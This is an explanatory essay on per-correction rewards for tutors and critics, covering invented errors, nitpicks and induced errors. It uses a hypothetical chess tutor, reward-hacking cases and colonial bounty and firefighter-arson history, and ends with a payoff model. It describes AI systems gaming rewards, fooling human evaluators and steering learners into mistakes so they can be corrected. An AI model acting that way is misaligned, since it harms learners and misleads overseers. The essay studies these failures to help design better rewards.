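# Arsonist-firefighter incentives in tutors and critics rewarded per correction

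## What can go wrong when a tutor or critic is paid per correction

A critic is a person or program that examines finished work and reports its faults, such as a proofreader or a language model that lists the bugs in a programmer's code. A tutor corrects a learner over many exchanges, and what the tutor does in one exchange can affect what the learner does in the next. Both jobs consist largely of finding mistakes, so an obvious way to reward them is with a per-correction reward, which grows with the number of mistakes they find or fix.

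A tutor or critic rewarded per correction does useful work when the errors are real, worth mentioning and not of the corrector's own making, but earns the same reward when they are not. A critic can report an error that does not exist (an invented error) or one too trivial to be worth the reader's time (a nitpick). A tutor can also cause a real error, or choose not to prevent one, and then collect the reward for correcting it (an induced error). Induced errors give the problem its name, after the firefighter who sets a fire and then fights it. They are related to the cobra effect, in which a reward meant to reduce a problem makes it worse.

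The worry with a human tutor is temptation, but an AI system can go wrong without temptation or any intention at all. Developers train many such systems by reinforcement learning: the program tries actions and receives a number as its reward, and a training procedure makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The procedure responds only to that number. Reward hacking is when a system earns its reward in a way that fits the reward as written but defeats its designers' purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts from researchers, gives an example from NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back to the surface. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs learned to stay near the top and kill monsters because this earned points, and according to the paper, they did not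 know that anyone disapproved.

### A chess program that earns a point per mistake

Suppose a developer builds a chess program to expose a player's weaknesses. It plays training games against him, and after each game it reviews his moves and earns one point for every mistake it points out. The program is a critic when it reviews a game, but it is also a tutor, because it chooses half the moves and will play him again tomorrow.

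Chess is a good example because it has, in principle, an exact definition of error. From any position, best play by both sides leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, define a blunder as a move that worsens this outcome for the player who makes it, for example by giving up a forced win. For positions with six pieces or fewer, they could look up the outcome in a tablebase, a complete list of these outcomes. For most positions with more pieces, neither people nor computers can work it out.

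A chess program rewarded for each correction can invent mistakes. It can label a sound move a blunder, add a plausible explanation, and earn a point. The player is poorly placed to object because he relies on the program to judge moves he can't judge himself. In a six-piece ending, a tablebase would immediately show that the claim was false. In the middle of the game, a second chess engine could dispute the claim, but could only offer its own judgement, not a proof.

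Something similar has happened in training. *Critique to Verify* (2025) studies verifiers, models that judge whether a proposed solution is correct. In one experiment, about 75% of the solutions in the training data were wrong, and the model soon drifted towards calling every solution false. That verdict was right about three times in four, even if the model ignored the solution's content. The model had no specific reward for condemning solutions, but the imbalance in the data was enough to make doing so rewarding. The problem went away when the researchers switched to equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

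A tutor can earn points for nitpicks without saying anything false. Chess engines commonly score moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a move's loss is the difference between its score and that of the engine's best choice. Duolingo, which teaches chess as well as languages, gives typical figures in its account of building a game review tool. The average loss is below 10 centipawns a move in a well-played game between top grandmasters, and might be below 30 in a strong amateur game. So an engine can usually find something to improve in even the best human games. If our player makes a move eight centipawns worse than the first choice, the program can truthfully correct him and earn its point, but he will have learned nothing he can use. A game of forty moves might yield dozens of such points.

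For much the same reason, Anderson and colleagues don't treat a move as an error just because an engine ranks another higher. The two moves may lead to the same result, under both best play and ordinary play. Even a large gap in the engine's evaluations doesn't show that the lower-ranked move is a mistake. In an example from Duolingo, a player with a queen and two pawns against a rook and a pawn trades the queen for the rook and pawn. An engine may score the trade as a large loss, but it virtually guarantees the win and is probably the most practical move.

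Real review tools therefore tend to measure how much a move changed the player's chances. *How are moves classified?*, a help page on Chess.com, describes a scheme that estimates the player's expected result from the engine's evaluation and the player's rating, then labels each move by how much it lowered that expectation. The developer still has to decide how large a drop counts as a mistake. A program rewarded per correction gets more reward when that threshold is lower, so it is important that the program does not set the threshold itself. Duolingo chose to show learners a few key moments and leave most moves without comment, which would reduce a per-correction reward.

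A count of corrections also doesn't distinguish objections about substance from objections about style. A procedure in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements by language models in industrial use, has this problem. It requires a model to name three specific flaws in its own answer, and the model may list only flaws of style when substantive ones were wanted.

The program can also induce errors in its other role, as the opponent. Suppose the player handles knight endings badly. At move 30 the program can choose between two continuations that both draw with best play. After the first, nearly any reply holds the draw. The second leads to a knight ending in which nineteen of the player's twenty legal moves lose. The program chooses the second, the player blunders, and the program correctly flags the blunder in its review.

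This kind of steering would not require much insight into the player. Anderson and colleagues studied 24.6 million decisions from fast online games and 880,000 from top-level tournaments to find what best predicts a blunder. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders significantly better than the player's skill or the time he had left. Their simplest measures of difficulty were the number of legal moves and the number of those that are blunders. The blunder rate generally rose with the share of available moves that were bad, and where only one move was right, it rose with the number of wrong moves. A program could therefore predict fairly well which positions would lead to blunders by doing little more than counting good and bad replies.

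Setting such traps can be legitimate. Chess players call it speculative play when someone chooses, from several moves of equal value, the one that gives the opponent the hardest problem. A good coach may do the same, since a weakness that never shows is hard to treat. Under a per-correction reward, however, points rather than the player's needs determine how often he lands in knight endings and what happens afterwards. A program would lose a dependable source of points if it taught him to play these endings well, but would keep it if it flagged each blunder, explained little, and brought him back to the same sort of ending the next day. The definition of an induced error therefore has to include errors that the tutor could have prevented and did not.

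### Why anyone would pay this way

The player wants to be better in a year. Improvement is slow to show and depends on much besides the coaching, such as how often he practises, whom he plays and whether he stays interested, but the number of mistakes in the review is available a minute after the game ends.

*Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) describes the same choice for a machine that vacuums floors. The aim is a clean floor, but it is easier to weigh the dirt the machine picks up. The chapter also lists an interactive English tutor that prints exercises, suggestions and corrections, and whose goal is to maximise the student's score on a test. The tutor is not rewarded for the corrections themselves, which seems right. But a test comes at the end of a course, and a training procedure needs feedback far more often. The designers of the NetHack programs had the same difficulty.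 Their programs won so rarely that a reward for winning alone would have given the programs nothing to learn from, so the designers used the game's score.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains the general problem in terms of the supervisor's time. A designer might like to reward an office-cleaning robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for several hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot learns from a signal that is quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

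Before any reward depends on it, the number of errors a critic finds may be quite a good measure of the critic's quality. Among honest critics, the one who finds more errors is probably better. The count becomes less reliable when a system is trained hard to raise it. Amodei and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. The robot ordinarily uses more bleach when it cleans more, so bleach consumption looks like a reasonable measure of cleaning. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can do best by pouring it down the drain. They identify this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

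### The robot that makes its own messes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.) describes the induced error in one sentence, saying that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward." The robot is hypothetical, and the sentence does not report an experiment. Just before this, the paper describes a different failure, in which a robot rewarded for not seeing any messes closes its eyes.

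The textbook version is more than twenty years older. In a footnote, Russell and Norvig warn that if success means the amount of dirt cleaned up, some clever machine is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* moves the example into the main text, where the machine instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. Russell and Norvig suggest rewarding the clean floor, for instance with one point for each clean square at each moment.

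The two versions have parallels in tutoring. Bringing in new dirt corresponds to teaching the learner a new bad habit, and dumping the old dirt corresponds to letting a corrected mistake come back. A reward can remove the incentive for one but not the other. *The Vacuum World*, exercise code for the textbook, gives the machine 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, minus a point for every step and 1,000 points if it fails to return home. The code counts the dirt the machine is holding, so dumping a piece and collecting it again would gain nothing, but new dirt from outside would still count in full.

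These machines are hypothetical, but trained systems have behaved similarly. A collection by Dharna and colleagues includes an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, whose team trained programs to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II. The programs earned reward for the damage they inflicted, and some enemy units had shields that recovered over time. The programs learned to avoid destroying these units and instead repeatedly damaged them and let their shields recover. In the same collection, a program playing the boat race CoastRunners circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race.

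Neither program was correcting anyone, and in both games the work renewed itself, so the program only had to leave it unfinished or go back for more. These cases therefore support the milder form of induced error, in which a tutor lets mistakes continue because it is rewarded for correcting them. They are weaker evidence that a system would learn to break something that works so that it could fix it.

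### A false report and damaged work

Invented errors and nitpicks give the player a misleading account of his game but leave the game as good as it was. Induced errors damage the work itself. In that case the player has lost an ending he might never have had to play, even though the account he receives is accurate.

The same distinction applies to the cleaning examples, where a robot that dumps dirt damages the floor and one that hides dirt only falsifies the evidence about it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated the second kind. A robot moved around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty, and could either carry dirt to a bin or put a rug over it. Its reward came from a sensor that registered covered squares as clean. After 500 rounds of training, the robot scored close to the maximum on the sensor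 but had delivered no dirt to the bin. Both the robot and the critic falsify the evidence, though the robot makes the floor look better than it is and the critic makes the game look worse.

Osei also points out that the robot found this trick so readily because covering dirt takes one action, which random trial soon hits on, whereas honest disposal takes a chain of actions. By the same reasoning, the chess program would probably learn to invent blunders well before it learned to steer players into traps, since a false "blunder" takes only a single label and a trap has to be prepared several moves ahead. This is a guess from a toy simulation on one fixed layout, and the StarCraft programs did learn a cycle that involved waiting.

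An inspector can also catch a tutor or critic who misreports the work, but will probably miss one who makes the work itself worse. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched video of a robotic hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Closer inspection works against invented errors as well. For example, rechecking move 14 with a stronger chess engine can show that nothing was wrong with it. Closer inspection can also weed out nitpicks, if the inspector asks whether each fault was worth raising.

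A closer look at the knight ending only confirms the blunder. Every error in the review is real, so the program has perfect precision (the share of reported errors that are real). To find a problem, the inspector would have to ask how the player got into that ending and how he would have done against an opponent with nothing to gain from his mistakes, and he can't answer those questions from the record of one game.

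Tutors and critics also differ in opportunity. A critic that sees a finished manuscript once, and has no part in the next one, can invent faults and pick at trifles but cannot cause the errors it reports. A tutor can do all three. However, a false report can itself lead to real errors if the learner acts on it. If the player believes that his sound fourteenth move was a blunder, he may give up a good opening for a worse one and make real mistakes there.

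## Cobra bounties, rat tails and firefighters who set fires

The chess program is made up, but people have long earned rewards for each problem they deal with. Colonial governments paid for each snake or rat killed, and some fire services pay their crews only when there is a fire to fight. People often cite the cobra breeders of Delhi, the rat-catchers of Hanoi and firefighters who set fires as warnings about such rewards. The evidence for these cases is uneven, and it is weakest for the most famous one, the cobra breeders.

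### The cobras of Delhi

The German economist Horst Siebert introduced the term "cobra effect" in a 2001 book of that name. In the story behind it, the British authorities in Delhi offered a bounty for every dead cobra. At first people killed many snakes, but then some people began to breed cobras for the income. When the authorities found out, they stopped paying. The breeders released their worthless snakes, and Delhi had more cobras than before.

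Historic UK, a popular history site, considers the story "anecdotal, yet plausible" in *The Cobra Effect*, while Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, regards it as made up. The most detailed search of the records is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group. The group found no contemporary record of a cobra-breeding operation and no prosecution. It isn't neutral, since it wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", which it considers a racist fable. Its records mostly concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal, not Delhi, but they do show how the rumour grew.

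In 1872 the government of Madras, a large province of British India, offered two annas (an eighth of a rupee) for every venomous snake killed. The monthly count rose from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 in March 1873, and the year's rewards came to £15,728. In May 1873 the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. That September the newspaper *Morning Advertiser* mentioned an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the money. The writer doubted that anyone needed to, because the uncultivated land seemed to have an endless supply of snakes. The Friends of Snakes Society concludes that the government was worried about cost, not fraud, which seems plausible given how fast the bill was growing.

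Officials nevertheless began to use breeding as an argument against bounties. In 1877 the Bombay government reasoned that higher rewards would encourage people to breed snakes, although it cited no case of this. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about rumours of breeding in two districts. The society published part of the reply by its secretary, H. M. Phipson, in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887). Phipson thought breeding "highly improbable". As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement, and he doubted that the two local vipers would do so without a carefully built snake house. In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, the senior medical adviser at the British government's India Office, added that breeding venomous snakes would never pay because they took so long to grow.

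These arguments make large-scale breeding unlikely, but they don't rule it out. Phipson himself thought that some people might have briefly kept pregnant vipers and claimed the reward on the young as soon as they were born. If officials paid for newborn snakes, breeders didn't need to wait for them to grow, which weakens Fayrer's argument. The society ended its note by urging that someone establish the truth soon. Nobody seems to have done so, and the belief persisted. According to Hansard (1907), the record of British parliamentary debates, an MP asserted that the rewards encouraged snake charmers to breed snakes. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this, and replied only that such rewards seldom cost more than £200 a year across India.

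Scholars have also paid little attention to the colonial bounty system as a whole, as Eickelbeck notes in *Wilde Hunde und anderes „Ungeziefer“*, so the lack of records is weak evidence that nobody bred snakes for the reward. It is a much better reason to doubt the usual Delhi story, because a government that discovered a breeding industry and then watched the breeders release their snakes would probably have recorded it.

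Phipson's explanation of the rumour is a better analogy for tutors than the rumour itself. He believed it came from people who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, so that they could claim the reward if the snakes were venomous. Someone who crushed the eggs at once would have earned nothing. A tutor rewarded per correction has a similar reason to leave a small misunderstanding alone until it produces a mistake he can earn a reward for correcting. Phipson thought the government should encourage the egg collectors, since the snakes would otherwise have hatched in the wild. But a learner is worse off when a tutor lets a misunderstanding grow than when he clears it up early.

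A trial in Bangalore gives firmer evidence of how people respond to a bounty. According to the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), Dr Edward Nicholson began paying eight annas for each cobra in 1873, and one group of villages began sending him bags of up to 20 at a time. When he cut the rate to three annas, he received considerably fewer. Nicholson concluded that no rate would work, because a low one would make no noticeable difference to the number of cobras and a high one would lead people to fetch cobras from distant places and keep them alive until they could sell them. The government would then pay without limit, and Bangalore would have nearly as many cobras as before.

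Nicholson predicted this but did not claim to have seen it happen. It requires no breeding, so Phipson's and Fayrer's objections don't apply. A cleaner paid by the amount of dirt removed could do much the same by carrying in dirt from outside.

The colonial records also contain some false claims. Nicholson described townsmen who arrived with a harmless snake tied to a long stick, followed by a crowd admiring their courage. They may well have believed that the snake was dangerous. There was also fraud. Friends of Snakes Society cites an 1878 paper by Fayrer on earlier bounties for wild animals, under which officials falsified records or paid inflated claims. So there is better evidence that people lied about the work than that they bred snakes. This is what one would expect if it is easier to make a false claim than to breed a snake, just as it is easier for a chess program to falsely report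 a blunder than to cause one.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

The historian Michael Vann, who brought the Hanoi case to modern attention, argues that it can replace the cobra story because, unlike that story, it can be proven. He prefers the name "rat effect" to "cobra effect".

By March 1902 the French colonial government had built more than 19 kilometres of sewers under Hanoi, most of them beneath the French Quarter. Rats had no natural predators there, and residents reported them coming up through the toilets. Scientists had recently linked rats to bubonic plague, which was spreading from southern China, so the government started a campaign to exterminate the rats. Reported kills between April and June 1902 totalled hundreds of thousands. But officials thought progress was too slow and also faced strikes, so they offered the public one cent for each rat, which people could collect by handing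 in only the tail.

Officials then noticed live rats without tails. The catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats into the sewers, where they could produce more rats with tails. The government cancelled the bounty.

The tail was meant to prove that a rat was dead, but a catcher could cut off a tail without killing the rat. A critic does much the same when it lists a fault that isn't there, because the list is supposed to show that it has examined the work carefully.

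The catchers falsely claimed to have killed rats, and the rats they released could breed and supply more tails. If the government had required the whole body, nobody could have collected the money for a live rat, but people could still have bred rats to kill and hand in. Similarly, a developer can stop a tutor from inventing errors by checking that every reported error is real, but this check doesn't stop the tutor from causing real errors.

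The reported kills don't show how many tails came from living rats, or whether Hanoi ended up with more rats than it would have had with no bounty. Fraud is also not always the reason a pest increases under a bounty. The US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, offered hunters $40 for each feral pig's tail, and the pig population grew during the programme in 2007–2008. Some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army, but a detailed study attributed the growth mainly to the hunt. Hunters' bait fed the pigs, so they had more young and more of the young survived. Hunters also preferred to shoot large males, whose loss hardly slowed breeding.

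People can also increase a count by dividing things up. The palaeontologist G. H. R. von Koenigswald paid people in Java for each piece of early human skull they brought him, and later discovered that they had been breaking whole skulls into pieces. A critic could report one confused paragraph as five separate faults. Each fault might be real, but the writer would learn nothing more from the longer list.

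### Firefighters who set fires

The usual figure for firefighter arson in the United States comes from the National Volunteer Fire Council (NVFC). According to its *Firefighter Arson*, media reports suggest that there are probably over 100 arrests a year among more than a million firefighters, or roughly one per ten thousand. The summary of NVFC's *Report on the Firefighter Arson Problem* (2015) gives the same number without mentioning that it is inferred from media reports.

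An estimate for wildfires lost a qualification in the same way. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Firefighting crews must contend with arsonists in ranks* (2002), Richard Mangan, a retired Forest Service administrator, estimated that firefighters deliberately start no more than 10 to 20 wildfires a year, out of an average of 116,000. A few months later, the U.S. Fire Administration's *Firefighter Arson* (2003) gave the estimate as 10 to 20, without the "no more than." The true number could be higher than either figure, since people tend to hear only about firefighters who confess or are caught in the act.

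According to the U.S. Fire Administration, there was no official count of fires set by firefighters because national arson reporting systems did not track them separately and fire records rarely included a suspect's occupation. A database could list a case only after a confession or conviction, which might take years. When the NVFC surveyed fire officials in every state in 1994, most states had no accurate numbers.

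South Carolina recorded 47 arrests of firefighters for arson in 1994, 30 in 1995 and three in 1996. Officials credited a statewide conference and the awareness training that followed it. But arrests had already fallen by about a third before the 1996 conference, so it cannot explain the whole drop.

#### Excitement and recognition

Firefighters who set fires have many of the same motives as other arsonists, including revenge and hiding another crime. The U.S. Fire Administration also lists motives particular to the job, chiefly wanting to look like a hero, practise putting out fires, or earn extra money. Guidance from the International Association of Fire Chiefs (IAFC) gives much the same list. Most cases seem to involve several motives.

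Excitement appears to be a more common motive than money for firefighters who set fires. It was the leading motive in an FBI study of 25 cases, in which 75 firefighters were responsible for 182 fires, especially among young firefighters who wanted to use their training and be seen as heroes. In St. Tammany Parish, Louisiana, investigators reported that firefighters burned eight abandoned homes and set several forest fires out of boredom, then went back to their stations and waited for the call. A firefighter in North Carolina would set fire to an occupied house and return to rescue the family.

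In one Tennessee case, a former volunteer firefighter wanted to rejoin his department, but the chief resisted. He and six other volunteers planned to burn a vacant house so that he could report the fire and regain the chief's confidence. The fire trapped him inside and killed him. He had expected credit rather than money for reporting a problem, and a critic is also rewarded for reporting problems.

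In the best-known American case, John Orr exploited the trust placed in him as chief arson investigator for the fire department in Glendale, California, setting fires while it was his job to investigate arson. A jury convicted him of setting a fire in a home centre that killed four people. Officials believe they might never have caught him if investigators had not recovered a fingerprint from a partly burned device at another fire.

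#### Money

In other cases, pay was clearly part of the motive. James King, a seasonal firefighter for the US Forest Service, pleaded guilty in 2001 to setting two fires in California's Cleveland National Forest. He admitted setting one because he wanted "a little extra pay", and reportedly set the other to see how fast it would spread. A court sentenced him to 30 months in prison and ordered him to pay $101,747 in restitution. In Oregon, a former Forest Service fire safety worker received a three-year sentence in 2000 for fires that the authorities said she had set to earn overtime.

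In 2002 prosecutors accused Leonard Gregg, a part-time firefighter on the Fort Apache Indian Reservation in Arizona who was paid only when a crew needed him, of lighting dry grass in the hope of earning $8 an hour. He pleaded not guilty that July. The fire merged with another, burned more than 465,000 acres and destroyed at least 423 homes. If the prosecutors were right, his possible wages were tiny next to the damage. Any reward based only on the repair carries this danger, because the person who collects it has no financial reason to care how large the loss is.

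#### The Boston fires

The fires set in and around Boston in 1982 and 1983 followed budget cuts. In 1980 Massachusetts had approved Proposition 2½, which limited property taxes, and Boston's fire department shrank from 2,000 firefighters to 1,400 and from 77 companies to 55. Eight men, including police officers, firefighters and civilians, then set between 163 and 260 fires. They began with dumpsters, which attracted little attention, and moved on to buildings. In July 1982 a television station received a letter from "Mr. Flare", who promised to continue until the city brought back its "deactivated police and fire equipment". That October a roof collapsed during a fire at an empty Marine barracks, injuring 22 firefighters.

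The men received no direct payment for most of these fires, although prosecutors alleged that a few were for profit. According to the usual account, they mainly wanted to make it seem that the city needed more firefighters and police, so that it would rehire those it had laid off. This incentive is less direct than pay per call, but it could affect any service whose budget depends on how much trouble it appears to face.

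The men's motives are in dispute, however. Leo Stapleton, then the fire commissioner, pointed out that none of the 257 men his department had laid off had set a fire, and that many of the fires came after June 1982, when the state legislature had already voted for a law that funded the rehiring. Gregory Bemis, one of the arsonists and the author of the "Mr. Flare" letter, testified that publicity was their main motive, but he also believed that they were the reason the law had passed. Another member of the group supported the budget cuts and hated the fire department. The budget may therefore have been partly an excuse, even though the arsonists stated their demand in writing.

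### How far the comparison with tutors holds

A bounty is open to anyone, so the governments in India and Hanoi did not know who would respond, and the people who brought in snakes or tails had no duty to keep the city free of snakes or rats. Firefighters are insiders whom the public trusts to deal with fires, and they know how their department responds. Tutors are in a similar position, because learners follow their advice and rely on them to explain what went wrong. But tutors who earn a reward for every correction are rewarded more like the rat-catchers in Hanoi, who were paid for each tail.

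The bounty cases are better evidence about the effect of pay than firefighter arson is. Nicholson received fewer cobras when he offered less for them, and the rat-catchers in Hanoi did only what they had to do to collect one cent per tail. Firefighter arson shows that people sometimes cause the problems they are supposed to fix, but it doesn't show that paying them per fire makes this more common. Most documented cases come from volunteer departments, but we can't conclude much from that alone, because volunteers far outnumber career firefighters and some are paid per call. To measure the effect of pay, researchers would need to compare similar departments that pay in different ways, but the national records did not identify which arsonists were firefighters.

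The cases about money, though fewer, are the closer match for a program that earns points per correction. Excitement and praise are rewards too, and a bored volunteer gets more of both when there are more fires, so the cases about excitement and praise are more relevant than they first appear. But a trained program has no boredom to relieve and no need for admiration unless its reward happens to encourage something similar.

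The rarity of firefighter arson is not much comfort either, because it is a poor guide to how often programs will cause errors that they then correct. A firefighter who considers setting a fire may think of the people inside the building, his colleagues, or prison. A program trained only to maximise a count of corrections has no comparable deterrent unless its developers penalise it for causing errors. On the other hand, a person can think of arson without ever having tried it, whereas a program usually has to try a trick by chance before training can reinforce it.

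The arson cases are more helpful for catching someone who causes problems in order to fix them. Colleagues became suspicious of King when he insisted there was a fire that nobody else could see or smell, then led the crew straight to it. The FBI's research suggests watching for a sudden rise in small fires in the area a fire company normally reaches first. The IAFC advises chiefs to look for patterns in the times and places of fires, then check who was at the scene. All of these methods use evidence beyond the individual fire, which may be genuine. The equivalent for a tutor would be to compare his learners' mistakes over many lessons with those of similar learners who have other tutors.

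In one industrial case, companies had a firefighter's control over the problem and were paid directly for fixing it, as with a bounty. Under a United Nations scheme that began in 2005, companies that destroyed greenhouse gases earned carbon credits they could turn into cash. One of the highest rewards was for HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Companies made more of the refrigerant to have more HFC-23 to destroy, and they collected millions of dollars in credits. The European Union suspended the credits in 2013. Auditors who keep a share of what they recover and researchers who sell reports of software bugs also earn more when they find more, but they usually have less control over how many problems exist.

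## When inventing or causing errors pays

A tutor or critic rewarded per correction can gain by inventing or causing errors, depending on the size of the reward, the penalty for a false correction, and how likely anyone is to notice. A simple model illustrates when each strategy increases the total reward, though its numbers don't come from any experiment.

Suppose the chess program is reviewing one of the player's games and can flag any move as a mistake. Let p be the probability that a given flag is right. A correct flag earns the program a reward w. An inspector catches a false flag with probability c, and the program then loses k. Otherwise, the false flag also earns w. Not flagging a move earns nothing.

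### The threshold for flagging a move

On average, a false flag earns (1 − c)w − ck. The average reward for a flag that has probability p of being right is therefore

pw + (1 − p)((1 − c)w − ck)

and the program gains by flagging whenever this is greater than zero.

If there is no penalty (k = 0) and the inspector misses some false flags (c is below 1), the average reward is positive for every value of p, even zero, so the program does best by flagging every move. Suppose the game has 40 moves and w is one point. The program assigns a 95% chance of being a mistake to each of three moves, 50% to each of another five, and 2% to each of the remaining 32. If it flags all 40, about six flags will be right and 34 wrong. If the inspector catches half of the false flags and strikes them out, the program is left with about 23 points. It would have earned about three by flagging only the three most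 likely mistakes.

Now suppose there is a penalty and the inspector catches every false flag (c = 1). The average reward is pw − (1 − p)k, so it pays to flag a move only when p exceeds k/(k + w). When the inspector catches only some false flags, the threshold is

(ck − (1 − c)w) / (c(k + w))

or zero if this is negative, in which case the program again flags everything.

The right threshold depends on what flags do for the player. Suppose a false flag does him four times as much harm as a correct one does good. A flag then helps him on average only if p is greater than 4(1 − p), which means a threshold of 0.8. The developer wants the program to have the same threshold. With w = 1, this takes a penalty of 4 if the inspector catches every false flag and 9 if he catches half of them. The penalty has to rise quickly as inspection gets worse:

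| Share of false flags caught | Penalty needed to deter any flags | Penalty needed for a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 0 | 4 |
| 50% | above 1 | 9 |
| 25% | above 3 | 19 |
| 10% | above 9 | 49 |
| 5% | above 19 | 99 |

A penalty equal to the reward doesn't deter false flags if the inspector catches only half of them. A false flag is then as likely to earn a point as to lose one, so its average score is zero, and any flag with even a slight chance of being correct is worth raising.

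With a penalty of 9 and the same inspector, the program would flag only the three moves it was 95% sure of. Its precision would rise from 15% to 95%, but its recall (the share of real mistakes that it reports) would fall to about half, because it would no longer flag the five doubtful moves. This is the right trade if false flags are four times as harmful as correct flags are helpful. If the harm and the help are equal, the threshold should be 0.5, and a penalty of 9 makes the program flag too few moves.

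*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic for language models that answer questions. It recommends that tests include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.8 the penalty is 4, as in the first row of the table. A false flag corresponds to a wrong answer, and silence to "I don't know".

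### Where a penalty can fail

The threshold applies to the true probability that a flag is right, but a critic can act only on its own estimate. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a critic gives some flags a 90% chance of being right when only 60% of them are. It will still make those flags, and on average each will do the player more harm than good. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) derives the threshold for answering questions but describes following it as idealised behaviour, since a trained model may neither follow the rule exactly nor estimate accurately how likely it is to be right.

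The catch rate also varies from one claim to another. Suppose half of the program's false flags concern endings that a tablebase covers, and the inspector catches them all, while the other half concern the middlegame, and he catches none. His overall catch rate is 50%, for which the table gives a penalty of 9. But the program never incurs that penalty for false flags about the middlegame, so training would probably push it to invent more of them. The developer therefore needs to know the catch rate for the claims that are hardest to check. If that rate is zero, no penalty will deter the program from inventing errors there.

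Large penalties are also risky if the inspector sometimes rejects a correct flag. Suppose he rejects one in ten. With a penalty of 9, a flag that is certainly right earns one point nine times out of ten and loses nine points the other time, so it earns nothing on average. The program then has no reason to flag anything, even the worst blunder in the game. With a penalty of 4, the same flag would still earn half a point on average. Better inspection is worth more than the table alone suggests because it lets the developer use a smaller penalty.

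Finally, the training procedure may discard the size of the penalty, as He and colleagues found in GRPO, a common way of training language models by reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model respond to the same prompt several times, then scores each response by subtracting the group's average from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

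Suppose the program reviews the same sound move eight times and flags it four times. With a penalty of 4, each flag earns −4 and each review without a flag earns 0. The average reward is −2 and the standard deviation is 2, so flagging scores −1 and not flagging scores +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the scores are the same and training discourages false flags equally. If the move is a mistake, flagging scores +1 and not flagging scores −1. If the program faces many moves that it can't tell apart, some sound and some not, training will therefore push it to flag them all when more than half are mistakes. Its threshold will be about 0.5, even though the developer chose a penalty meant to make it 0.8.

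The size of the penalty affects GRPO training only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. When they reproduced an earlier method that used GRPO, the model refused about equally often whether the prompt asked for 10%, 50% or 90% accuracy. They then stopped dividing by the standard deviation, and scaled down the rewards for high targets to keep the largest penalties from destabilising training. With these changes, as the target rose from 10% to 90%, a small language model went from refusing about 19% of questions to refusing about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the penalty, although it still fell short of the 90% target. These models answered questions and did not look for errors, but GRPO could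 cancel out the size of a critic's penalty in the same way.

### Nitpicks

A nitpick is correct, so it earns w in this model and never incurs the penalty. To discourage nitpicks, the developer has to consider how valuable a flag is as well as whether it is correct.

OpenAI's automated code reviewer follows a rule described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The rule multiplies what a correct finding would save by the probability that the finding is correct. It then subtracts the effort a person needs to check the finding, and the harm of a false alarm multiplied by the probability of one. Suppose a bug report would save a programmer ten minutes if correct, takes two minutes to check, and wastes another forty if false. It is worth making only if it is at least 84% likely to be correct. A report that would save one minute but takes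 two to check isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct. The paper gives the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

A reviewer can use the rule to decide what to report, but the rule can serve as a reward only if someone can estimate the savings. A per-correction reward avoids the need for that estimate because it gives the same reward for correcting a typo as for correcting a serious bug.

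### When it pays to cause an error

Induced errors are real errors, like the player's blunder in the knight ending, so checking whether flags are true does nothing to stop them. In the model, p is then 1 and the average reward for the flag is w, regardless of c and k. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because it is always below 1.

Causing an error pays when the expected fee is greater than the effort plus the expected penalty for being found out. In symbols, this is

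qw > e + df

where q is how much the tutor raises the chance of an error that he can then correct, e is the effort, d is the probability that someone discovers what he did, and f is the penalty if they do.

Suppose the player would blunder one time in ten after the program's ordinary move and six times in ten after the move into the knight ending. Setting the trap then raises the chance of a blunder by 0.5, which earns the program an extra half a point on average. Both moves draw with best play, so the trap doesn't weaken the program's position. If an inspector recognises one such trap in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 50 points to make the ordinary move the better choice for the program.

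A better chess engine would help the inspector reject false flags but not recognise traps, so the developer can raise c almost to 1 without changing d.

Stricter checks on flags could lead to more induced errors. While the program can invent blunders freely, it gains little by causing real ones, at least if the number of corrections per game is limited. Once false flags lose points, it needs real blunders, and those it has set up are especially safe to flag because it can predict where they will occur. This follows from the model's assumptions, and only an experiment could show how often it happens in training.

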